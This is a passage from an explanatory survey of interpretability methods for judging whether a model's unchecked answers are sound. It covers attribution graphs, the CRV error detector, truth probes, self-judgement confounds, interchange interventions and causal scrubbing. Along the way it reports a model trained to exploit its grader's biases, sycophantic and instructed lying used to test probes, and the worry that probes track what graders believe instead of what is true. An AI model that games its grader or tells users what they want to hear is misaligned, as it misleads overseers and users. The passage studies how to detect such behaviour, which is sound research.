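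Edges also show whether an active feature had any effect. Anthropic's researchers studied a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. A comparison of active features would therefore show it in both honest and biased answers.

The graphs showed that the bias features mattered much more in some answers than in others, so answers that served the same bias could come largely from different mechanisms. The model tended to add a second, self-referential poem after the one requested, which the grader supposedly liked. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability that it started a second poem from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, another supposed preference of the grader, ordinary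 cooking features contributed most. Training had apparently taught the model to suggest chocolate in recipes without relying much on the bias features.

An edge in a graph is specific to one prompt, so we might prefer to compare the underlying weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. But millions of features share the same channel, and many pairs have large weights between them by accident, although they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these accidental connections by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. This makes the connections much easier to interpret, but the product is zero for any two features that were never active together in the data, however large the real weight. An unchecked answer that combined two familiar features for the first time could depend on such a connection.

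We could also compare measurements of the whole graph, such as its number of nodes or the length of its paths, regardless of which features appear. This avoids the problem of overly specific features, since the graphs for 36 + 59 and 42 + 57 may have the same shape even if their features differ. But two completely different computations may also have graphs of the same shape.

A graph's shape also depends partly on the substitute. For one analogy about capital cities, a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step path in which every feature represented Copenhagen, while Ameisen and colleagues' preferred transcoder collapsed the whole path into features in the first layer. In graphs of a single prompt of this kind, the average path length was 3.7 with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the preferred one. Shapes can therefore be compared only between graphs made with the same substitute.

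### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

The most thorough test of graph shape looks for wrong answers, not for a change of mechanism. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, suspected that a model's graphs look different when it makes a mistake. Their method, *Circuit-based Reasoning Verification* (CRV), checks each step of a written solution by Llama 3.1 8B:

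1. Replace the MLP in each layer with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which 128 can be active at once.
2. Build an attribution graph for the last word, or part of a word, in the step.
3. Prune the graph and reduce it to a list of measurements, which Zhao and colleagues call its *structural fingerprint*.
4. Train a classifier on the fingerprints of steps already known to be right or wrong, and use it to judge other steps.

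The fingerprint includes the number of active features, how many are in each layer, their average and maximum activations, how densely the nodes connect, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output. It also includes the model's confidence in the next word. It doesn't include which features are active. If we swapped an addition feature for a multiplication feature with the same layer, activation and connections, the fingerprint would be identical.

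Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on arithmetic expressions, on logical expressions of "true" and "false" (the Boolean task), and on GSM8K, a public set of mathematical word problems. The table compares CRV with the best of ten other methods, which included probes and measures of the model's confidence. The false alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps.

| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best rival | False alarms, CRV | False alarms, best rival |
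|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% | 63% |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% | 88% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% | 86% |

CRV beat all the methods it was compared with on every task, and its lead on arithmetic was large. About 120 of every 10,000 arithmetic steps are wrong. CRV would catch 114 of these and accept about 6,200 correct steps, so the error rate among accepted steps would fall from 1.2% to about 0.1%. On GSM8K, the error rate would fall from 6.6% to 1.7%, but CRV would also reject four out of five correct steps.

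False alarms also add up over a long solution. If each correct arithmetic step has a 37% chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, a correct five-step solution has only about a 10% chance of avoiding one. A correct 20-step proof would almost never avoid one. Zhao and colleagues offer CRV as a way to study errors and say it takes too much computing to be a practical verifier.

The labels were also imperfect. For arithmetic and Boolean expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if a program and a larger language model agreed about whether it was right. For GSM8K they relied on the larger model alone, which had agreed with people 84% of the time in a sample of about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps. The Boolean figures come from only about 50 wrong steps, because 0.2% of the 126,624 steps were wrong, or roughly 250, and Zhao and colleagues held back a fifth of the data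 for testing.

### What CRV detects

Part of the signal is present before the model takes the step. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of the previous step instead, the AUROC on arithmetic fell from 0.925 to 0.860, which is still better than any rival method. On GSM8K it barely changed (0.702 and 0.703). They suggest that the earlier graphs may contain signs of the model's plans. Alternatively, the classifier may partly be recognising difficult problems, which could be useful but would tell us less about whether a particular step followed a sound procedure.

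Zhao and colleagues also removed one group of measurements at a time. On arithmetic, removing the measurements of connections and paths hurt least, lowering the AUROC only to 0.909. Removing the measurements of how active and influential the features were lowered it to 0.883. So even "shape" is a loose description of what CRV relies on, because much of its success comes from how strongly the features respond.

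The most worrying result for anomaly detection is that when Zhao and colleagues reduced the fingerprints from GSM8K to two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the region occupied by correct ones. Some correct steps lay in an area of their own, but the errors did not. If the full fingerprints are arranged the same way, a detector that flags whatever lies far from the trusted set would accept many of the errors and flag some of the most clearly correct steps. CRV can avoid this only because it trains on labelled errors as well as correct steps.

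That makes it important to know whether a classifier trained on errors people can check also works on errors they can't. Zhao and colleagues came close to testing this by training on one task and testing on another. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Tested on | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on Boolean | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.696 | 0.551 | 0.905 | 0.765 |
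| Boolean | 0.616 | 0.759 | 0.458 | 0.652 | 0.588 |
| GSM8K | 0.570 | 0.444 | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.626 |

Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beat the best competing method, and two did worse than guessing. A classifier trained on Boolean expressions usually gave correct GSM8K steps higher error scores than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signs of error are specific to each kind of task.

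Training on all three tasks together worked much better, and on GSM8K it was slightly better than training on GSM8K alone. But this requires labelled errors from every kind of task, including the one we want to vet. CRV also kept its lead over other methods on longer arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. This is encouraging, although the test is easier than training only on short expressions and then judging long ones.

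Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct a mistake. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, Llama added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. This intervention is better evidence about the cause of one error than any of the AUROCs. It also required knowing which feature was active, and the fingerprint leaves that information out.

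### Wrong answers from the right documents

A second study, *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found differences in shape on another kind of task, answering questions using documents retrieved by a search system. Models often get these questions wrong even when the documents contain the right answer. Guo and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each set.

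Their graphs are coarser than Ameisen and colleagues' because each node sums all the features at one position in the text. The researchers measured six properties of each graph, including the length of its longest path, how densely its nodes connect, and how much influence passes through a single node. On all three sets, the graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and spread their influence more evenly. Wrong answers tended to have short, fragmented graphs dominated by a few nodes. A second model, Qwen 3 8B, showed a similar pattern.

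Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on 250 graphs of correct answers and 250 of incorrect ones from each set, and tested it on the other 500. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer was right. Asking the model is a weak baseline, as Claude's account of its arithmetic suggests, and Guo and colleagues didn't compare their classifier with a probe or with CRV. Half of the test answers were wrong by design, so the classifier's accuracy would probably differ on ordinary questions.

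They call their classifier a detector of unfaithful answers, but its training labels record only whether another language model judged each answer correct. If the model reached the right answer by a lucky shortcut, its graph was still used as an example of sound reasoning.

In the graphs for wrong answers, the question had less influence in the early layers and the retrieved text had more. Guo and colleagues found better evidence that this pattern is related to the errors by trying to counteract it. They strengthened attention within the question, weakened early attention to the documents, and strengthened the question's later influence on the answer. On 667 questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. Most of the errors remained, so either the change fixes the problem only partly or most errors have other causes.

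### Does one task use one circuit?

Both studies compare right answers with wrong ones. To extend trust from one right answer to another, we also need to know whether a model has a single circuit for a task. Addition is a good test because researchers know every right answer and can try all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

Claude doesn't seem to have one general procedure for these sums. In 2024, Nikankin and others described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each narrow down the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules in Claude, such as "say something ending in 5" and "say something around 50". They also found features that connect the rules, and suggested calling the result a "graph of heuristics". Almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers.

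Like the adding routine with the three-column limit, such a set of rules can be reliable on short numbers and fail on longer ones. For sums like 36 + 59, the last digit and an estimate accurate to within 4 are enough to identify the answer. Suppose a model used the same two routes for 36,036 + 59,059, with an estimate accurate to within 0.5%. The correct answer is 95,095, but about 95 numbers in that range end in 5, so the model would need another rule for the middle digits or would have to guess. The graph would still contain the two familiar routes, and a comparison that counted each one as a match could accept the guess.

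Researchers also disagree about how to describe the rules. Ameisen and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from how models represent numbers and found separate calculations for the remainders after dividing by 2, 5, 10 and 100. This overlaps with Ameisen and colleagues' account, since a number's last digit is its remainder after dividing by 10. But it doesn't fit some of the important features in Claude, such as one for numbers that start with 95. Ameisen and colleagues say their features aren't guaranteed to be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

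Goodfire found a similar disagreement in GPT-2 Small. Hanna and others had traced how the model chooses a later year and found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote those after it. Goodfire built a graph for 1711 and found features that respond just before larger numbers, as expected. But the two most influential features it describes promoted larger numbers regardless of the starting year, so they could favour 62 even when that year was 1790. The graph came from a single prompt, and a feature's effect in isolation may differ from its effect alongside the others. Still, two reasonable methods described the same small mechanism noticeably differently, even in such a tiny model.

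Reusable parts might make vetting easier. There are only 55 unordered pairs of last digits, so 55 well-chosen sums could test the last-digit route for every pair of whole numbers. We could then check parts instead of whole answers, and count an unchecked answer as familiar if it used only tested parts. We would still have to test how the parts fit together, because the features for 4 + 5, for example, can produce either the final answer or an intermediate one.

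Claude reuses its parts widely. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where Claude predicts when an observation will end, and in academic references. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the feature for the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that a sum and a citation can share part of a circuit. But the citation also depends on Claude remembering when the journal began. If it misremembered and added 36 to 1949, the last digits would still be 6 and 9, so the same feature would be active, but the year would be wrong by ten.

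## Do probes trained on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

To compare circuits, we need a rule for when two of them match, and researchers haven't agreed on one. A truth probe seems to avoid this problem. We use it to look for a sign in the activations that the model represents an answer as true, so we don't have to decide whether the answer came from a familiar mechanism. But we can train the probe only on checked answers, so its value depends on whether it still works on unchecked ones.

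### Training a probe and moving it

A truth probe scores a statement by a weighted sum of activations, with coefficients that researchers fit to statements they know to be true or false. They usually take the activations from one layer at the end of the statement, where the model has processed all of it. If *h* is the list of activations for one statement and μ is the average over the training statements, the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

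σ(*w* · (*h* − μ))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers call the fitted coefficients, *w*, a *truth direction*. In a simpler method, *difference in means*, *w* is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

To test *transfer*, researchers keep *w* fixed and apply it to a different kind of statement. A made-up example with two neurons shows how this can go wrong. We train a difference-in-means probe on the first four statements and then apply it to the last two:

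| Statement | True? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Munich is in Germany | Yes | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris is in Germany | No | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Munich is in France | No | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | No | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Paris is not in Germany | Yes | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The average is (3, 1) for the true training statements and (1, 1) for the false ones, so *w* is (2, 0) and the probe uses only neuron 1. That neuron responds to how closely the city and the country are associated, so the probe is right about every statement like those it was trained on but wrong about every statement that contains "not".

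Real probes can fail in the same way. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this failure in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect on other such statements from layer 4 onwards. But on statements containing "not", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. With a few checked examples of the new kind, we would notice the reversal and choose another layer. Without any, a reversed probe would look as convincing as an accurate one.

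### What transfer can show

When a probe does transfer, the model probably represents something that the old and new questions have in common. A probe that only takes a weighted sum of activations is too simple to work out where Paris is, so the information must already be in the activations. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe trained on statements about animals then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the model's real weights.

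A probe that works on both the old and new questions does not show that the model handles them by the same mechanism. The model may represent a theorem as true in the same way whether it derived the theorem or recalled it. A probe that works in both cases relies on a shared readout, which is weaker evidence than a shared computation would be.

The quirky models answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on Alice's questions usually gave the correct answer to Bob's questions too, even when the models applied the faulty rule. So the probes transferred between two sets of answers that a mechanistic anomaly detector is supposed to tell apart.

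A probe may give the correct answer when the model's output doesn't, which can be useful. But it means successful transfer can't establish the second premise of the shared-mechanism argument, that the new answer came from the same mechanism as the trusted ones.

### From easy questions to hard ones

In their main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe compared the model's activations after a "true" answer with its activations after a "false" one. Its AUROC was 0.79. For comparison, probes trained on all of Alice's correct answers reached 0.87 on her hard questions, and probes trained on Bob's faulty answers reached 0.53 when scored against the truth. The transferred probe therefore closed

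(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

or about three quarters of the gap. This average includes some large differences between tasks. The probe closed 92% of the gap for review sentiment, 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions.

The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to answer. We can't tell these probes apart using Alice's questions, because the model is trained to answer her correctly. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. This rule needs no labels for Bob's questions, so we could also use it for unchecked answers. It worked for models trained to have two ways of answering, but it might not work for others.

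Bao and colleagues tested transfer on ordinary models. They trained probes on short factual statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on statements with "not", "and" and "or". Probes transferred better in more capable models. Those trained on positive statements transferred to negative ones on none of the six topics with Llama 2 7B, and on all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe only had to beat chance.

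They also used a probe to filter answers to trivia questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question 20 times, and 55.29% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of them, and 64.06% of the accepted answers were right. From these figures we can work out what happens to 10,000 answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5,141 | 388 | 5,529 |
| Wrong | 2,885 | 1,586 | 4,471 |

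The probe rejects only 7% of the right answers, but it accepts 65% of the wrong ones. Filtering with the probe helps, though more than a third of the accepted answers are still wrong.

Trivia questions usually require remembering one fact, while a proof can have hundreds of steps. Poulis and colleagues studied this difference by making the same kind of question longer. For example, "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities requires the model to recall five locations and keep count. They also used sums with one, two or three operations. They found that truth directions were reliable mainly for recalling facts and broke down when the model had to compute and store intermediate results. Probes could first separate true from false in the early-to-middle layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and for counting five or more cities.

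The exception was asking whether exactly two of two cities are in France. This is formally a counting question, but the model can answer it by checking that both are, and the probes behaved as they did for simple facts. So the way a question is phrased isn't enough to tell us which layer to use. We would also need to know how the model solves it, which is what we hoped to avoid by using a probe.

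When Poulis and colleagues instructed the model to assess whether a statement was correct, the model's truth directions changed considerably, and probes could transfer better to questions about recalled facts. A probe therefore has to be tested with the same kind of prompt it will be used on.

### Many kinds of truth, and two kinds of lie

These results leave open whether a model has one general representation of truth or a separate one for each subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that it has both, along with directions that work for only some subjects. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and covered five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical, and truth within a work of fiction.

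Within each of these five domains, probes had AUROCs above 0.95, and a probe trained on any one of them worked well on the other four. But the probes did poorly on two new tests:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an invented user biography, such as a mathematician with a PhD who believes the answer is A. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.
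- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement then did what the user expected, so the researchers counted a *true* statement as the lie.

Truth probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. In the other direction, a probe trained on the inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because of how the inverted set is labeled. A probe that followed literal truth on that set would learn it backwards and score near 0 on ordinary statements, while one that followed honesty in context should score near 1. The probe seems to have learned a mixture of the two.

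Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist even when a probe trained on one domain fails to find them. This is reasonable if "general" means that one weighted sum works on every domain tested. But such a sum can work even if the domains share nothing. Suppose neuron 1 represents truth in mathematics and is 0 for history, while neuron 2 represents truth in history and is 0 for mathematics. Adding the two gives a perfect probe for both subjects. The same sum would fail on law if neuron 3 represented truth there. Ying and colleagues also raise the possibility that general directions are combinations of more specific ones.

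They have some causal evidence for this reading. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they measured the gap in Llama 3.1 8B's log-probabilities between the right answer and a wrong one of the same type. They then changed the model's activations along various truth directions. Domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, and testing on factual questions favours directions found on factual data. Still, the model may not use the general direction to produce its answers, even though a probe can read truth from it.

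Ying and colleagues found that they could predict how well a probe transfers to a new domain by measuring how closely its direction agrees with that of a probe trained on that domain, after allowing for how much the activations vary in each direction. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure of similarity. But it requires enough checked answers to train a probe on the new domain, in which case we wouldn't need to transfer the old one.

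Nor does a probe's record necessarily survive further training of the model. Truth probes had an AUROC of 0.74 for sycophantic lies on the base version of Llama 3.3 70B, before its developer trained it to be an assistant, and 0.62 on the assistant version. (For this comparison, the researchers left out the ethical statements.)

### Would the probe learn what a grader thinks?

In the diamond example, Christiano and colleagues worried that training would produce the human simulator instead of the direct translator. A linear probe can't simulate a person, but it could read the language model's representation of what people believe instead of what is true. Representing people's beliefs helps a model predict the text it learns from, because people wrote that text. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth, and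 that this raises questions about systems that know more than people do.

If graders supply the training labels, their mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose they mislabel 20 of 1,000 statements. A probe that predicts what a grader would say matches all 1,000 labels, while a probe that reads the truth matches 980. Training would wrongly favour the first probe, and so would a test on more statements labelled by the same graders.

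ARC considered several ways to penalise the human simulator and found counterexamples to them. One idea was to reward answers that depend more on the AI's internal state, since a simulator that sees only the video would ignore it. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary as much as required without being any more truthful. If the simulator was already much simpler and faster than the translator, it would remain simpler and faster after this change.

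Another method looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite, confident scores. Because it needs no human labels, we could fit the probe to the hard questions themselves. But negating a statement also reverses other properties, such as whether a particular person would agree with it. When Mallen and colleagues fitted this kind of probe to all of their questions instead of only Alice's easy ones, the share of the gap it closed on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%.

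Label-free methods can also work only with ideas already prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only to pick the better poem, the method did no better than guessing. But a prominent idea may also be wrong, and human opinion may be more prominent than truth.

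Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this concern. They compared label-free methods with *easy-to-hard generalisation*, the practice of training on easy labelled questions in the hope that the result works on hard ones. Studies from 2023 and 2024 had reported encouraging results for it, and Canavan and colleagues suspected that the test questions were too clean. They built three harder kinds of test:

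- **A distracting feature.** They took pairs of solutions to mathematical word problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one at random, for instance by adding that a character agreed with it. They also used political statements that a model could sort by accuracy or by party.
- **Lopsided training data.** In one test, 99% or even 100% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, and the task was to pick out malicious ones.
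- **Questions without an answer.** They mixed word problems with political value judgements, which a good method should give middling scores.

No method did reliably well on any of the three tests. On the political statements, most methods detected the party even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Combining several methods helped only partly. These tests resemble real unchecked answers more closely than the earlier ones. For example, in a collection of manuscripts, most results may be right, some questions may have no clear answer, and a polished style may be easier to detect than a sound argument.

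### When the model endorses its own mistake

A probe could also learn what the *model* thinks of its answer. A model's own judgement is usually right on easy questions, so a probe for that judgement would look like a probe for truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by collecting answers on which they disagree, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

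1. Lu had each model answer each question eight times. There were 5,549 mathematical problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a character in a film.
2. For each question that the model got right at least once and wrong at least once, Lu picked one right and one wrong answer at random.
3. Lu asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept the pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30% both times.
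4. Lu recorded the activations at the end of each answer, before the model saw the question in step 3, so a probe couldn't simply read the model's reply.

This gave four groups of answers. For Qwen2.5 7B on the mathematical problems, the counts were:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2,139 | 168 |
| Answer is wrong | 1,719 | 588 |

The *conflict cases* are the wrong answers the model endorses and the right answers it rejects. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher, whereas a probe for self-judgement should score the endorsed wrong answers higher.

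Another made-up example shows how a probe trained on correctness can follow self-judgement instead. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and neuron 2 is 2 for endorsed answers and −2 for rejected ones. We train a difference-in-means probe on answers where the two agree, so right answers are at (1, 2), wrong ones are at (−1, −2), and *w* is (2, 4). The probe separates these perfectly, with scores of 10 and −10. But a right answer that the model rejects, at (1, −2), scores −6, and a wrong answer that it endorses, at (−1, 2), scores 6. The model does represent correctness, but the probe's score depends more on self-judgement because self-judgement has a larger effect on the activations.

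Lu fitted a difference-in-means probe using only the correctness labels, on either the mathematical problems or the film questions, and tested it on the conflict cases from the other domain. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, the probe tended to rank wrong-but-endorsed answers above right-but-rejected ones. The third column of the next table gives the probability that it does so for a random pair with one answer of each kind. For a good correctness probe, this would be below 0.5.

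Lu also calculated two directions from the averages of the four groups. The *self-judgement direction* is the difference between the averages for endorsed and rejected answers, calculated separately for right and wrong answers and then averaged. The *correctness direction* is the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers, calculated separately for endorsed and rejected answers and then averaged. The last two columns give each direction's AUROC for the property it was built to detect.

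| Model | Trained on → tested on | Correctness-trained probe prefers the wrong-but-endorsed answer | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Films → mathematics | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Films → mathematics | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
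| Qwen2.5 14B | Mathematics → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Films → mathematics | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Mathematics → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Films → mathematics | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transferred every time, and the correctness direction was below chance every time. The transferred correctness direction still carried some information about correctness. When Lu analysed all four groups together, right answers scored higher than wrong ones on this direction, but the effect of self-judgement was two to four times as large. On the conflict cases, where the two effects oppose each other, the effect of self-judgement outweighed that of correctness.

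Even when Lu trained and tested within one domain, on different questions, the correctness direction performed above chance in only one of eight cases, Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.693.

Answer length and the probability the model assigned to its words don't explain the gap between the two directions, which remained in all eight cases after Lu adjusted for both. The pattern also held on multiple-choice exam questions and on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, neither of which had been used to fit the directions. In all 16 of these tests, the self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 and the correctness direction scored below it.

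The conflict cases aren't typical answers, however. Lu selected questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident judgements, so the results don't show how often an ordinary probe would be misled. The models are small by current standards, and Lu tested only simple linear directions. A more flexible probe, or one trained for a particular task, might detect correctness better. The results also don't show whether the model's self-judgement comes from checking its answer or merely from being committed to what it has just written.

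Lu's results are compatible with those of Mallen and colleagues, because the two studies separate different things. The quirky models were trained to give Bob wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, so the truth differed from the models' output but probably not from their own judgement. A probe for self-judgement would therefore have done well. Such a probe could catch a model that states something it represents as false, though it might miss sycophantic lies, and it would not catch a wrong answer that the model judges to be correct.

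Honest mistakes matter a great deal for unchecked answers. Suppose a probe read Qwen2.5 7B's self-judgement perfectly and we accepted every mathematical answer that the model endorsed. From the table of four groups, we would accept 3,858 answers, of which 1,719 (45%) would be wrong. Accepting everything would give 50% wrong answers, since Lu picked one right and one wrong answer per question, so the probe would hardly help. With Llama 3.1 8B on film questions, only 24% of the accepted answers would be wrong, but we would reject two thirds of the right ones. An unchecked question could resemble either case, depending on how good the model's judgement is on that kind of question.

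On checked questions, we can find this out by repeating Lu's experiment, and we can discard probes that rank the conflict cases incorrectly. But to find conflict cases among unchecked answers, we would have to know which answers are right. If the model endorses a false lemma and the probe also gives it a high score, their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

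## How can a claim of shared mechanism be tested or proved?

Researchers can test a claim of shared mechanism by stating a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses, changing the network's activations, and checking whether its output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Distances between activations, correlated losses and matching graphs measure how much one answer resembles others, but nobody knows how much resemblance is enough to establish a shared mechanism.

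### Swapping one intermediate result

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call this kind of tampering an *interchange intervention*. Suppose a network adds three numbers. We think that it adds the first two, stores the result at a particular place in its activations, and then adds the third. We can test this as follows:

1. Run the network on 5 + 1 + 2 and record the activations at that place.
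2. Run it on 2 + 3 + 4, but replace the activations there with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with the prediction. The stored 5 should have become a 6, so the network should answer 6 + 4 = 10.

Other outputs would point to other explanations:

| What the activations at that place represent | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 2 + 3 = 5 |
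| The full total | 8 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

One successful swap proves little. If we had recorded the activations from 5 + 1 + 7, the first two rows would both predict 10, because 2 + (1 + 7) is also 10. The hypothesis has to predict the result of every swap. If it does, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that each change to a step of the algorithm has the same effect as the matching change inside the network. Researchers usually report the share of swaps for which the algorithm and the network agree, known as *interchange intervention accuracy*. The theory doesn't say which swaps to try, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, so a high score may partly reflect a choice of easy swaps.

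This test needs no verified answers, because it compares the network with a hypothesised algorithm rather than with correct answers. We could confirm that a network uses the three-column adding routine on 9,999 + 1 by swapping in carries from other sums, even if we didn't know the total. The network would pass even though the routine gets this sum wrong, so the test shows only whether the mechanism is familiar.

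Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with words such as "every" and "no". A network based on the language model BERT got 88.5% of the test questions right, while an older type of network got 46.3%. They tested the hypothesis that the network computes how matching phrases in the two sentences are related and uses this to reach its answer. At each place they examined, they swapped activations between every pair of 1,000 examples, about a million swaps.

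The hypothesis was only partly right, so the researchers looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted result in both directions. For almost all the phrase types, they found a sizeable group in the BERT network and a much smaller one in the other network. This suggests a workable definition, that two answers share a mechanism if we can swap their intermediate results and predict what happens. But the 1,000 examples were all questions that the network had answered correctly, so we don't know whether wrong answers would have joined the same groups, which is what someone vetting unchecked answers would most want to know.

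The experiment also shows why a probe is weaker evidence than a swap. Probes could read the relation between two phrases from nearly every place that Geiger and colleagues examined, but swaps showed that the network used it at only a few of them.

A swap tests a particular place in the network, but a network may spread one quantity over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore matches each step of the algorithm with a set of directions in the activations instead of individual neurons, and uses an automated search for the best directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, so interchange interventions work on fairly large models, at least for simple hypotheses. However, Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*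 warns that researchers who test the wrong places may miss structure. A failed swap could therefore mean that the new answer came from another mechanism, or only that we looked in the wrong place.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation also implies that some things don't matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Lawrence Chan and others, 2022) tests this by making, all at once, every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is correct.

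For example, suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The explanation says that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C does nothing useful. We run the network on (5, 6, 7) and make these replacements:

- Part A can take its activations from (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
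- Part B can't, since 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. It needs another input whose second number is greater than 3.
- Part C can take its activations from any input at all.

We apply the same rule to whatever feeds into each part, and so on back to the network's input, then measure how well the network still performs. A score of 100% means the network does as well as before, and 0% means it does as badly as it would with the right answers shuffled.

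Redwood Research tested a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Explanations of which attention heads matter, what they check, and how some of them do it scored between 84% and 88%, depending on which heads were covered in detail. Covering all of them in detail lowered the score to 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail. Redwood also studied *induction*, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". A simple explanation scored 35%, and adding several more routes that the information could take raised the score to 86%.

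The method catches incomplete explanations but also accepts some false ones. The most serious problem for unchecked answers is that it can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If graders find every true statement in the trusted set convincing, the hypotheses "this part represents truth" and "this part represents what graders believe" permit the same replacements and get the same score, so the human simulator and the direct translator would both pass.

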